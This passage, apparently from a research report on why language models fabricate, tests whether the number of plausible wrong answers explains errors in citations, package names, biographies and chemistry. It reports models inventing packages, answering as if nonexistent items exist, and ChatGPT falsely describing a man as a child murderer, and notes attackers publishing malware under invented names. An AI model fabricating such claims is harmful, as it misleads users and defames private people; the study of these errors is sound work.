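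The prompt may explain why accuracy on years did not improve with citations at all. Without that explanation, the result would look like strong evidence against the ratio, since the year has the fewest alternatives. The prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 as the example year. Niimi prints four of the faulty references beside the correct ones, and GPT-4.1 dated all four 2023, although the papers appeared between 2020 and 2022. It may have copied the template even when it had learned the real year. Niimi suggests instead that GPT-4.1 estimated when research on a topic was most active and wrote a year from that period, but copying the template is a simpler explanation.

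When GPT-4.1 got the year wrong, it sometimes changed the volume to match. One of the four papers appeared in volume 63 of *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 dated it 2023 and put it in volume 66, the correct volume for that year. ChatGPT had also matched volumes to years for the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. The page numbers can't be derived from a rule, and GPT-4.1 wrote 84–96 instead of 139–144.

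### Invented packages in two registries

With package names, we can compare whole registries instead of fields. When a programmer asks for code, a model often recommends packages to install, and some of them do not exist. For *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7% of those cases the package did not exist.

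Churilov gave the same prompts to five models from 2025 and 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November 2026. The table compares the two studies. The npm counts come from different sources, so the drop from 5.1 million to 4.2 million does not mean the registry shrank.

| Study | Language | Registered packages | Invented share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Python | 573,000 | 15.8% |
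| Spracklen and colleagues | JavaScript | 5.1 million | 21.3% |
| Churilov | Python | 857,000 | 4.4% to 6.0% |
| Churilov | JavaScript | 4.2 million | 1.7% to 2.9% |

If the two languages have similar numbers of plausible names, the one with the larger registry has fewer false names for each true one. The strong hypothesis therefore predicts fewer invented names in JavaScript, which had the larger registry in both the 2024 and 2026 comparisons. The 2024 results showed the opposite, while the 2026 results matched the prediction for every model, so registry size cannot explain both.

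The hypothesis could fit the 2024 results, but not those from 2026, if a larger registry also makes more false names plausible. A large registry contains many naming styles, and each new style suggests further names, so the ratio might be higher for JavaScript.

Differences in method may account for part of the reversal. Spracklen and colleagues collected install commands and asked the models to list the packages their code needed. Churilov used install commands and import statements, the lines that load a package into a program. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name, and Churilov's list of such cases covers only about 1,157 names. Some correct Python imports therefore still count as inventions. Churilov found that Python remained worse with the known cases removed, but the true gap may be smaller than measured.

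In both languages, differences in what models know and how often they abstain are clearer than differences in the ratio of plausible false package names to real ones. The open models in the 2024 study invented an average of 21.7% of the packages they named, while DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger open model, invented 4.8% in 2026. All 16 models in the 2024 study invented more Python packages when prompts concerned topics or packages that had become popular in the past year, which they had seen less of in training.

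GPT-5.4-mini had the highest abstention rate of the five models, declining to answer or giving no usable code for 31.5% of prompts. Of the packages it named, 5.0% were invented, the highest share of the five, but only 2.2% of its replies contained an invented package, the lowest share. Whether it ranks worst or best therefore depends on whether unanswered prompts are counted.

### Smaller registries and false premises

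Rust and Ruby should extend the comparison because their registries are smaller than those of JavaScript and Python, but the Rust evidence is hard to use. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, classed 22.2% of the package names in Rust code as inventions. Nearly half of these were parts of Rust's standard library, such as "thread", that the study classed as outside packages. Other common "inventions", such as "trefcell" and "thashset", are standard Rust names with an extra "t" in front, apparently because of an error in extracting names from the code.

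These problems may also explain why model size made no difference. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model had a rate of 20.4%, and the largest, with 64 times as many parameters, had 20.1%. If much of this rate reflects how models refer to the standard library, it is a poor measure of how many package names they remember.

Measurement can also distort the Python figures. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that counting Python's built-in modules as inventions can inflate Python's measured hallucination rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. These modules come with the language and aren't listed in any registry, so a simple lookup wrongly flags them.

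Djire and colleagues then put made-up package names into their prompts. Across eight small models, the share of recommended packages that were invented rose by up to 45 percentage points. Ruby had the highest rates, from 80.9% to 95.2%. Its small registry leaves more plausible names unused, but models have probably also seen less Ruby code, and this result can't separate the two effects.

When a prompt names something that does not exist, a model has no correct details to give about it. *Refusing the Impossible* describes a request for help with a nonexistent npm package, and 16 of the 17 models tested responded as if the package existed.

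In the example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip for a package that does not exist. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, described another nonexistent package as a Microsoft product.

### Names that models invent repeatedly

Invented package names recur far more than invented references do. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same false name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Of the distinct invented names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

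Churilov found 104 package names that all five models had invented. If the models had guessed uniformly among billions of possible names, they would almost never have produced the same ones. They were choosing from a much smaller set of names, which still included false ones.

The shared invented names are also close to real ones. Of the 104, 54 are one edit (a character added, removed or changed) away from the name of a registered package, and 81 are within two. Other invented names are real names from the wrong registry. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the invented Python packages exist in npm, while only 0.17% had once existed in PyPI and then disappeared.

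Models often have some information that a name is false. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether packages were valid, three distinguished real names from invented ones, including names they had invented themselves, with more than 75% accuracy. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* found a similar result for unanswerable questions.

A package name can also become real after a model invents it. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, someone had registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. Anyone can collect the names that models tend to invent and publish harmful code under them. Looking up the name in the registry then no longer reveals the mistake, because the package exists.

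## Biographies: dates, degrees and little-known people

Facts about people separate the effect of the false-to-true ratio from that of exposure better than identifiers do. Everyone has 364 wrong birthdays, whether they are a head of state or a retired schoolteacher, yet models make far more errors about obscure people than about famous ones. The ratio alone therefore doesn't determine the fabrication rate.

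### Counting the wrong answers

The number of possible answers varies widely from one biographical fact to another. In the table, the employer is one of 1,000 universities, and the full birth date is that of someone aged 30 to 70. Each dissertation title has the form "X, Y, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", where X and Y are chosen from 200 research topics.

| Fact | Possible answers | Chance that a blind guess is wrong |
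|---|---|---|
| Day of birth | 365 | 99.7% |
| Employer | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Full birth date | About 14,600 | 99.99% |
| Dissertation title | 39,800 | 99.997% |

Going from a birthday to a dissertation title adds only about 0.3 percentage points.

The title pattern comes from a real fabrication. In May 2025, for the OpenAI paper on hallucination, Adam Kalai and his co-authors asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation.

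| Model | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT | 2007 |

All three titles are wrong, and so are the years, because Kalai finished in 2001. The models also named three different universities, so at least two of those are wrong. Still, the titles suit a machine learning researcher, and every year given is within six years of 2001. The models had evidently learned Kalai's field and roughly when he was a student.

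Such partial knowledge narrows the possible answers much more for some facts than for others. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist in Stockholm who describes himself as not widely known, asked more than 30 models for his own biography and checked the replies against his life. Five models gave the wrong year for his doctorate, each off by one year. Four models gave the wrong dissertation topic, each naming a different one.

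The strong hypothesis would predict fewer errors about the year than about the topic, because the year is easier to guess. But about as many models got the year wrong as the topic. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, and Monperrus does not report how many models mentioned each fact.

### The same questions about famous and obscure subjects

The OpenAI bound on birthday errors depends on how many birthdays appear only once in the training data, and an obscure person's birthday is more likely to appear only once. Tests on real models also suggest that errors depend on how much a model saw about a subject in training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped the subjects of factual questions by monthly Wikipedia page views and sorted the answers of LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, into three classes.

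| Answer | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, but based on something the model had learned about the subject | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong and unconnected to such knowledge | 94% | 34% |

The total share of wrong answers fell from 95% to 48%. If both groups of subjects received the same kinds of questions, the ratio of plausible false answers to true ones was the same for both and cannot explain the difference.

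Errors based on real information were more common for better-known people, because a model can only confuse details about someone if it has learned something about them. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes one such error, in which ChatGPT presented a veteran court reporter as a criminal after mixing him up with the cases he had covered.

A test with only two possible answers removes most doubts about the ratio of falsehoods to truths. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked several models 2,925 questions about scientists, each with one right and one wrong candidate, so the ratio was always one and a blind guess would be wrong half the time. When at least one candidate was among the most famous 1%, the error rate fell in all eight model settings tested, from 10.87% to 5.11% for a GPT model on a high setting and from 38.36% to 27.80% for a DeepSeek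 model on a low one.

The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two, although one might expect them to pick the more famous name when unsure. The GPT model's error rate was 8.20% in those cases and 13.52% in the others. It probably knew enough about the famous scientist to rule that person out. If so, exposure helps a model both learn the right answer and eliminate wrong ones.

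Exposure also affects whether a model answers at all. For *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages on all kinds of subjects. They ranked the pages by their centrality in Wikipedia's network of links, as a proxy for exposure. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet gave a higher share of wrong answers about the least prominent pages. Llama-3.1-405B declined more questions about those pages, and the share of its answers that were wrong stayed roughly constant.

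Llama declined 56.8% of all the questions and got 31.6% right, while GPT-4o declined 4.1% and got 52.6% right. But GPT-4o was wrong on about 43% of the questions, compared with about 12% for Llama. These 2024 models faced the same kinds of questions with the same numbers of possible answers, so GPT-4o's extra errors came mainly from answering more often.

### Whole biographies

A request for a biography doesn't specify which facts to include. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, a standard test of generated biographies that splits each one into separate claims and checks them. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), the test contains 183 biography prompts about subjects from the Wikidata database and checks the claims against English Wikipedia.

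Newer models do much better on these prompts. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor o3 on FActScore and two sets of prompts from a similar test, LongFact. The newer model made less than a fifth as many factual errors, both with and without web browsing. However, o3 also graded the replies, by listing the claims in each one and looking them up online.

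The improvement was much smaller on the short questions of SimpleQA, where neither model could search. gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, and o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% wrongly. This may be partly because SimpleQA's questions are harder. A short question also requires one particular fact, whereas a biography can leave out a birth date without anyone noticing. gpt-5-thinking may have learned to omit details it is unsure of, in which case it would state a smaller share of the facts it doesn't know.

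Monperrus's results also suggest that a model could do well by leaving details out, because he counted errors per biography rather than per claim. Thirteen models made no errors about him, while gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. The longest reply also came from gpt-oss-20b and was eight times as long as the shortest, which came from GPT-5-nano and contained no errors. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors, but the later Gemini 3 Pro made four, including a wrong dissertation topic.

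A model can also score well by being vague. In an example from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), the checker rejected the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was active in the civil rights movement in Mississippi, but accepted that she was an activist and, twice, that she was a community leader. Many more general descriptions than specific ones are true of any given person, so vague claims have a lower ratio of plausible falsehoods to truths. The ratio therefore indirectly affects the measured error rate, because a model can make claims that are harder to get wrong.

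Measured accuracy also depends on the reference used to check the claims. The same paper checked biographies of 489 people against the web and then against each person's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, and measured accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points for methods that produced long replies. Two training methods looked worse than the untrained model when checked against the web but better when checked against Wikipedia.

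Obscure people tend to have shorter Wikipedia articles, so a checker that relies on Wikipedia will reject more true claims about them. This probably exaggerates the effect of fame. Monperrus avoided the problem by checking everything himself, but his test covers only one person. The two-candidate questions about scientists avoid it too, because the test fixes the right answer in advance.

### Made-up people with controlled exposure

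Page views and links only approximate exposure, so researchers control it directly by training models on fictional people. Allen-Zhu and Li developed this method in *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They generated 100,000 people with unique names and drew each person's details at random, except for the city where the person worked, which was always the city of the employer's headquarters. Birth dates had 67,200 possible values (200 years × 12 months × 28 days), while most other details had between 100 and 1,000.

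In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues adapted this method to track learning over time. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and home city. A program wrote each biography by choosing a sentence template for each detail and putting the sentences in random order. The researchers trained a model from scratch with 44 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They tested it on each person's details using wordings it had never seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

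The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each value was, for example how many people were born in Shanghai. Its performance then stopped improving for a while, at the best level possible from those frequencies alone. Finally, it began to connect people with their own details. Doubling the number of people almost doubled the length of the middle phase, apparently because the model had to train on several biographies of the same person before it could learn that the details belonged to that person.

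Zucchet and colleagues also made some people appear more often than others. Moderately unequal exposure shortened the middle phase, because the model could learn how to recall facts by training on the people it saw most. But after that phase, the model was slowest to learn the details of the rarest people. Everyone's details came from the same pools of values, so the ratio of plausible falsehoods to truths was the same for common and rare people.

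Like Miao and Kearns, the researchers do not report varying how many possible values each detail has, so their experiment also does not show whether having more possible values makes facts harder to learn.

The researchers then tested the model on people who were not in its training data. The best prediction for these strangers gives each value, such as a birthplace, a probability equal to its share of the population. But as soon as the model began learning about individuals, it also started making confident wrong predictions about strangers. It concentrated its probability on fewer answers without having any more information about them, like the imaginary model that always answers "17 March". It was still less confident about strangers than about people it had seen.

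### Why half-known people draw guesses

Zucchet and colleagues' model could not learn to abstain because every biography in its training data was complete. Chatbot developers can teach abstention during post-training, which can make use of a model's lower confidence about unfamiliar people. An unfamiliar name is a fairly reliable sign that the model has not learned the person's birthday.

A person the model only partly knows is a harder case. The model recognises the name and may have learned the person's field, country or employer, which makes some answers look more likely than others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, and much less whether the answer is true. If abstention depends on those states, a model that recalls something relevant will tend to answer even when it lacks the fact in question.

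When Monperrus asked Qwen3-235B for his biography, it replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from the same family, wrote a biography with seven errors, including an invented thesis title and the wrong university.

Bang and colleagues compared real subjects with invented ones on a larger scale, although none of their invented subjects were people. They asked 13 models about businesses, events and products that other models had made up, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. The researchers also made up names of species and medicines by recombining words from real names. The table shows how often four of the models declined to answer questions about real subjects, and how often they did not treat the invented ones as real.

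| Model | Real subjects | Invented businesses, events and products | Invented species and medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 81% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 98% | 89% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 87% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 22% | 5% |

All 13 models were more cautious about invented businesses, events and products than about real subjects. The comparison is rough, because the models were asked short factual questions about the real subjects and given open requests for information about the invented ones. The benchmark HalluHard found the same pattern when comparing invented items with obscure ones.

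The models treated invented species and medicines as real more often, and four models were less cautious about them than about real subjects. Familiar parts in these names can make an unknown item seem partly familiar. When asked about the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei*, a Claude model replied that it belonged to the genus *Koponeniella* and was native to Mexico. It could derive the genus from the name, but it invented the country. An invented person with a common first name and surname might cause similar errors.

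Another of Bang and colleagues' results does not support this explanation. They grouped the invented businesses and events by how often the city or country appeared in books. They argue that models should be fooled most often when the place appears with medium frequency, because the limits of a model's knowledge are least clear to it there. But they report that models were fooled least often in those cases.

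Developers partly determine how much a model must recall before it answers. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, GPT-4.5 had a hallucination rate of 19%, according to Techzine. The site also reported that o3 made more claims than earlier models, and therefore more correct and more incorrect ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the same pattern on a test covering 41 topics, where Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers.

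### A false murder story

Fabrications about private people can do serious harm. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. The story was false but contained some real information, including the city where he was born, according to Agence Europe's *European NGO NOYB files complaint targeting ChatGPT for its defamatory results*.

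Holmen's question had no single correct answer, so a ratio of false answers to correct ones can't describe it. The model could have replied with the little it had learned about him or said that it knew nothing. Instead, it invented an event and added it to the few details it had right, which made the story harder to dismiss. Holmen said he feared that people would think there is no smoke without fire.

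On 20 March 2025, the Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, alleging that OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR. heise online reports that noyb had filed another complaint in 2024 about a wrong date of birth. In that case, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but couldn't correct the date.

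In the Holmen case, noyb has asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. Zucchet and colleagues' experiments suggest that fine-tuning can also erase things a model already knows. When they trained their model on new people, its knowledge of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, and mixing in the old biographies only partly prevented the loss. A large commercial model may lose less, and suppressing one false story is a smaller change than teaching a model about many new people.

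ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, and noyb attributes this to the chatbot's ability to search the web. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026.

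## Chemistry: where rules exclude some falsehoods

Chemistry may have the highest ratio of false answers to true ones of any field where models fabricate, because atoms can combine into more molecules than anyone could list. It also has rules that exclude many false answers. A carbon atom normally forms four bonds, so a program can reject a structure containing a carbon with five bonds without looking anything up. A model has to recall other details, such as a compound's registry number or the last digit of its boiling point.

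Models make many errors on both rule-bound and remembered details. Errors on rule-bound details fall when models reason for longer, and errors on remembered details fall with more exposure to those details. In both cases, the number of plausible alternatives stays the same.

### Possible molecules and registered ones

Nobody knows how many drug-like molecules (small organic compounds that might work as medicines) are possible. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, cites two of the best-known estimates, which differ by 27 orders of magnitude. The table adds two others and compares each with the CAS Registry, the standard catalogue of known substances. The registry held more than 294 million substances in March 2025. Heavy atoms are all atoms except hydrogen, and a dalton is roughly the mass of one hydrogen atom.

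| Estimate | Size limit | Possible molecules | Per registered substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishchuk and colleagues, 2013 | 36 heavy atoms | 10³³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| University of Jena | 500 daltons | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Bohacek and colleagues, 1996 | 30 heavy atoms | Over 10⁶⁰ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Morales Parra and colleagues, 2026 | 500 daltons | 10¹¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁰⁸ |

The most famous estimate of the number of possible small molecules, 10⁶⁰, is also one of the least secure. The University of Jena's *How many small molecules could be out there?* traces it to a figure caption and a long footnote of rough calculations, which Bohacek's team itself presented as incorrect at every step. People have repeated the figure so often that Google's Gemini now gives it as the answer. The highest estimate comes from *Elucidating the Size of Chemical Space with Assembly Theory* (Morales Parra, Patarroyo and colleagues,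 2026), which extrapolates from a database of nearly a billion small molecules.

These ratios count possible molecules, not all of which are false answers. If a user asks for a new drug candidate, an unregistered molecule may be a discovery, as in Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiment with materials. The false-to-true ratio applies to questions with a known answer, such as the structure of aspirin. A model that roughly knows a compound's size or composition also has far fewer structures to choose from.

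Even then, many possible structures remain. According to the University of Jena page, the program MOLGEN built 615,977,591 structures with a mass of 150 daltons from only carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. If a chemist could reject all but one in a million of them, about 616 would be left, and a blind guess would still be wrong 99.8% of the time.

### Which details follow a rule

Chemists often write a structure as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Aspirin is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. The letters are atoms, the equals sign is a double bond, the brackets enclose branches, and the two 1s mark where a ring closes. Brackets must be paired, every ring number must appear twice, and every atom must have a permitted number of bonds (its valency).

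These rules exclude many strings, but plenty of wrong ones remain. Moving aspirin's acid group to the position opposite the ester group gives `CC(=O)Oc1ccc(C(=O)O)cc1`. The result obeys every rule and has the same formula as aspirin, but it is a different compound.

Aspirin's systematic name, 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, follows the conventions of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). Someone who knows those conventions can work out the structure from the name, or the name from the structure, but has to learn the common name "aspirin" separately.

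| Detail | What rules supply | What must be remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Valid SMILES string | Everything | Nothing |
| Systematic name of a given structure | Everything | Nothing |
| Structure of a compound given by its common name | The form of the answer | Which compound it is |
| CAS Registry Number | The last digit | All the other digits |
| Melting point | A rough estimate | The measured value |
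| Spectrum | Approximate positions of the peaks | The reported peaks |
| Reported yield | A range from 0% to 100% | What one laboratory obtained |

### The check digit for water

A CAS Registry Number has up to ten digits in three groups. An archived CAS page notes that the number "has no chemical significance", so nobody can work it out from the structure. The last digit is a check digit. Starting from the digit just before it and moving left, one multiplies the digits by 1, 2, 3 and so on, adds the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 10. LIMSWiki's *CAS Registry Number* works through the sum for water, 7732-18-5:

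**(8 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 4) + (7 × 5) + (7 × 6) = 105**

The remainder is 5, which matches the last digit. Whatever the other digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits is correct, so one random string in ten passes. The string 7732-18-4 fails, but 7532-18-5 passes because its sum is 95.

A model that had learned to calculate the last digit would always pass the check without knowing any more about the substance. About a billion numbers satisfy the rule, so one picked at random from them has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being correct. About 29% of them belong to other registered substances, and the remaining 71% belong to none.

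The check digit cuts the false-to-true ratio from about ten billion to one billion, but a blind guess is still almost certain to be wrong.

There seems to be no published audit of how often models invent registry numbers. One would be fairly easy to do, because CAS lets anyone look up nearly 500,000 common substances for free. It could also show whether models have learned the check-digit rule. Nearly all the numbers they make up should pass the check if they have, compared with about 10% if they haven't.

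### Valid structures of the wrong compound

Language models have largely learned to write valid structures. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) used models to convert chemical names into structures, and 90.2% to 95.1% of the results were chemically valid. But Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the correct structure only 75.6% of the time. If its validity rate was within that range, 60% to 80% of its errors were valid structures of the wrong compound, which a check for chemical validity alone would miss.

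The reverse task, naming a given structure, depends entirely on rules, because the question contains all the necessary information. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) included this task in ChemIQ, a test of 816 short-answer questions. They gave models SMILES strings for 100 drug-like molecules and accepted any name that standard software could convert back into the right structure.

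GPT-4o named none of the molecules correctly. The reasoning model o3-mini named 10% correctly at its lowest reasoning setting and 29% at its highest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro named 44%. These 2025 models are now old, but o3-mini's improvement is informative because the molecules and their possible wrong names were the same at both settings. More reasoning gave the model more chance to apply the rules.

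Accuracy also depended on the molecule's framework. Runcie and colleagues asked o3-mini to name molecules with three halogen atoms attached to different frameworks. It was right at least 80% of the time for benzene, which has a single ring, and about 20% of the time for naphthalene, which has two fused rings. Three different halogens can be arranged in 10 distinct ways on benzene and 84 on naphthalene, so a blind guess would be wrong 90% of the time for benzene and 99% for naphthalene. That difference is too small to explain why the model's error rate rose from at most 20% to about 80%, but the rules for numbering fused rings are also harder to apply.

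The number of possible answers may have affected accuracy in one of the simplest tasks. The models counted rings more accurately than carbon atoms, and Runcie and colleagues suggest that lucky guesses helped, since no molecule had more than six rings. The weak hypothesis predicts this kind of effect when few answers are possible.

A later test required both rules and memory. In *ChemInsight*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 50 single-step questions. Given a compound's common name, the models wrote the correct systematic name 44.5% to 78.8% of the time and the correct SMILES string 29.4% to 56.6% of the time. Both tasks require a model to first recall which compound the common name refers to.

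Both answers describe the same structure, so the number of wrong compounds is the same for both. The models may have seen more systematic names than SMILES strings in training. Grading could also have contributed, because a program checked SMILES strings for an exact match, while a language model judged the written answers.

Hu and colleagues found that reasoning models answered about 90% of questions about chemical properties correctly, so applying a rule to a whole structure was harder for them than stating a property, even though stating a property relies partly on memory. A rule reduces errors only if the model can apply it reliably. DeepSeek-V3, for example, could not reliably count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

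High scores on ChemBench, a broader chemistry test, are weaker evidence about fabrication. Leading models outperformed the human chemists in the ChemBench study, but most of the test's questions are multiple-choice. Runcie and colleagues point out that models can often answer such questions by elimination. The format also removes nearly all the plausible wrong answers that a model would have to avoid in an open answer.

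### Formulas and half-lives

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 528 prompts about molecules and crystals. They divided the molecules into four groups, from well-known compounds to recent ones. The molecular formulas the models gave were never wrong for the best-known group but were wrong 58% of the time for the most recent. Errors were most common for new drugs such as lenacapavir and sotorasib.

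Even a small molecule's formula has enough plausible alternatives to make a blind guess almost useless. Changing each number in aspirin's formula, C₉H₈O₄, by up to two gives 124 other formulas. Valency excludes the 50 with an odd number of hydrogen atoms. A blind guess among the other 74 and the correct formula would be wrong 98.7% of the time. Newer drugs are often larger molecules, so their formulas may have more plausible alternatives, but these could raise the error rate by little more than one percentage point.

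On the same compounds, GPT-5.5 got 1% of its formulas wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 got 10% wrong, DeepSeek v4 Pro 20% and Qwen3-235B 46%.

Polat and colleagues found a similar pattern for the half-lives of 63 radioactive isotopes. An obscure isotope's half-life takes no more text to write than a famous one's. The models gave the correct half-life 98% of the time for famous isotopes and 44% of the time for superheavy and exotic ones. Some of the drop came from missing answers, but 41% of the half-lives the models did give for the superheavy and exotic group were wrong.

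Errors on physical properties are hard to measure because a property can have more than one correct value. Polat and colleagues first compared the models' figures for band gaps, an electronic property of materials, with values calculated by a method that underestimates them. This flagged 116 figures as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. When the researchers accepted values from either method, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero.

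### Remembering the third digit

The published value of a measured property is partly systematic and partly arbitrary. A chemist can estimate a compound's solubility from its structure but usually can't predict the value's third digit, which often falls within the measurement error. A model that repeatedly gets that digit right has probably memorised the value.

*In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) measured how often three Gemini models reproduced published values to three digits. The antiviral data was published after the models' training cutoff, so they could not have memorised it.

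| Property | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weights | 100% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Boiling points | 75.1% | 60.0% | 37.1% |
| Antiviral potency | 0.33% | 0.02% | 0.26% |

Ignoring the decimal point, three digits allow 900 values, so each property has 899 false values for every true one. Yet accuracy ranges from 100% to almost zero. Atomic weights appear in many textbooks and tables, while the antiviral results did not appear in the training data. A wrong third digit may still be a reasonable estimate, so not every miss is a fabrication.

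The same research group then tested 22 models on 12 collections of chemical data. In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) gave each model a SMILES string and asked for a property to three digits. They checked whether the answers matched the data more often than guesses based only on the distribution of values in each collection. On average, a guesser who has the first digit right will get the next one right about one time in ten.

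Most of the evidence of memorisation came from five of the 12 collections, covering boiling points, solubility, toxicity and the energy released when molecules dissolve in water. Across all 12, the highest rate of exact recall had a correlation of 0.88 with how often the molecules appeared in three large bodies of web text. Its correlation with how often the data file's column headings appeared was only 0.20, so the models may have learned many values from other sources that repeat them.

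Reasoning also helped models recall values. When Busch and colleagues raised the reasoning setting from its minimum, the number of model–collection pairs with clear evidence of memorisation rose from 47 to 89 out of 264. For the toxicity data, a model has to convert the reported dose using the compound's molecular weight and then take a logarithm. Models may have remembered the original measurement and needed the extra reasoning to convert it. This doesn't explain the rise for the solubility data, which need no conversion.

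### The same drug under two identifiers

In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) asked seven open models about 896 approved drugs. They asked the same question about each drug in two prompts, changing only whether they identified the drug by its common name or its SMILES string. The table shows the range of correct answers across the models.

| Question | Given the common name | Given the SMILES string |
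|---|---|---|
| What does the drug treat? | 22.5% to 43.5% | 0.9% to 3.7% |
| Does it contain a benzene ring? | 57.9% to 76.7% | 80.1% to 94.6% |
| How many nitrogen atoms does it have? | 5.5% to 41.6% | 21.2% to 65.6% |

Comparing the columns isolates the effect of rules, because the possible answers are the same on both sides. Comparing the rows would mix in the effect of the number of possible answers, which is two for the benzene question and many for the first question. The SMILES string shows the rings and atoms, so the model can work out the second and third answers. The string doesn't show what the drug treats, so the model has to remember that, and it has presumably read about a drug's uses mostly in texts that call the drug by name.

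Failure to recognise the drug does not fully explain the low scores for SMILES strings. One chemistry model, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, correctly named 62 of the drugs from their strings. It gave the right use for 40.3% of those 62 when prompted with the name, but for only 3.2% when prompted with the string. Adding the name beside the string restored more than 90% of the lost accuracy in all six models for which Saadi and Wang report this test.

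Each of the two identifiers helps with some questions and hinders others, depending on whether the model can derive the answer from it or has learned to associate the identifier with the answer. The ratio of falsehoods to truths is the same whichever identifier is used, so it cannot alone determine errors. The simple formula for the fabrication rate also does not allow for a fact being "known" in one prompt and "not known" in another.

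### Values that do not exist, and procedures

Some chemical questions have no true answer. Helium has no melting point at normal pressure, because it stays liquid however cold it gets, and some elements decay too quickly for anyone to measure their melting points. *What do Large Language Models know about materials?* (2025) asked three small models, with 1, 2 and 3 billion parameters, for the melting points of the elements. The larger models reproduced real values more accurately, but all three still gave melting points for helium and the short-lived elements. They did so less often when the prompt told them what to write if no value existed.

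Evidence on invented laboratory procedures is limited. The closest test comes from XtalPi, which develops *SureRoute* (2026), a system for planning how to make a target molecule. XtalPi's chemists inspected the first route each system proposed and counted it as a hallucination if another part of the molecule would interfere with a reaction or if the chemistry was implausible. They rejected 18.9% to 27.4% of the routes from leading language models, 14.3% to 19.7% from specialised models, and 4.6% from SureRoute.

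An expert can recognise these errors from chemical principles. But a made-up temperature or yield for a sensible reaction would pass the same inspection, and there seems to be no good measurement of how often models invent such details. The same is true of made-up spectra. ChemIQ showed that reasoning models could work out the structures of 73% to 94% of small molecules from simulated spectra, so they had learned much of the relationship between spectrum and structure. That skill could also help a model invent a convincing spectrum for a compound that nobody has measured.

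## Fabrications found in court filings and published papers

In the tests described so far, researchers asked models questions and counted the wrong answers. Court filings and published papers instead contain the fabrications that got past a lawyer or an author. A fabrication is counted in these totals only if someone used a model, failed to check its output and was then found out. The totals therefore don't measure how often models fabricate, and they can't be used to decide whether models invent more in law or in medicine.

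### What a discovered case measures

The number of fabrications that people discover in a field is a product:

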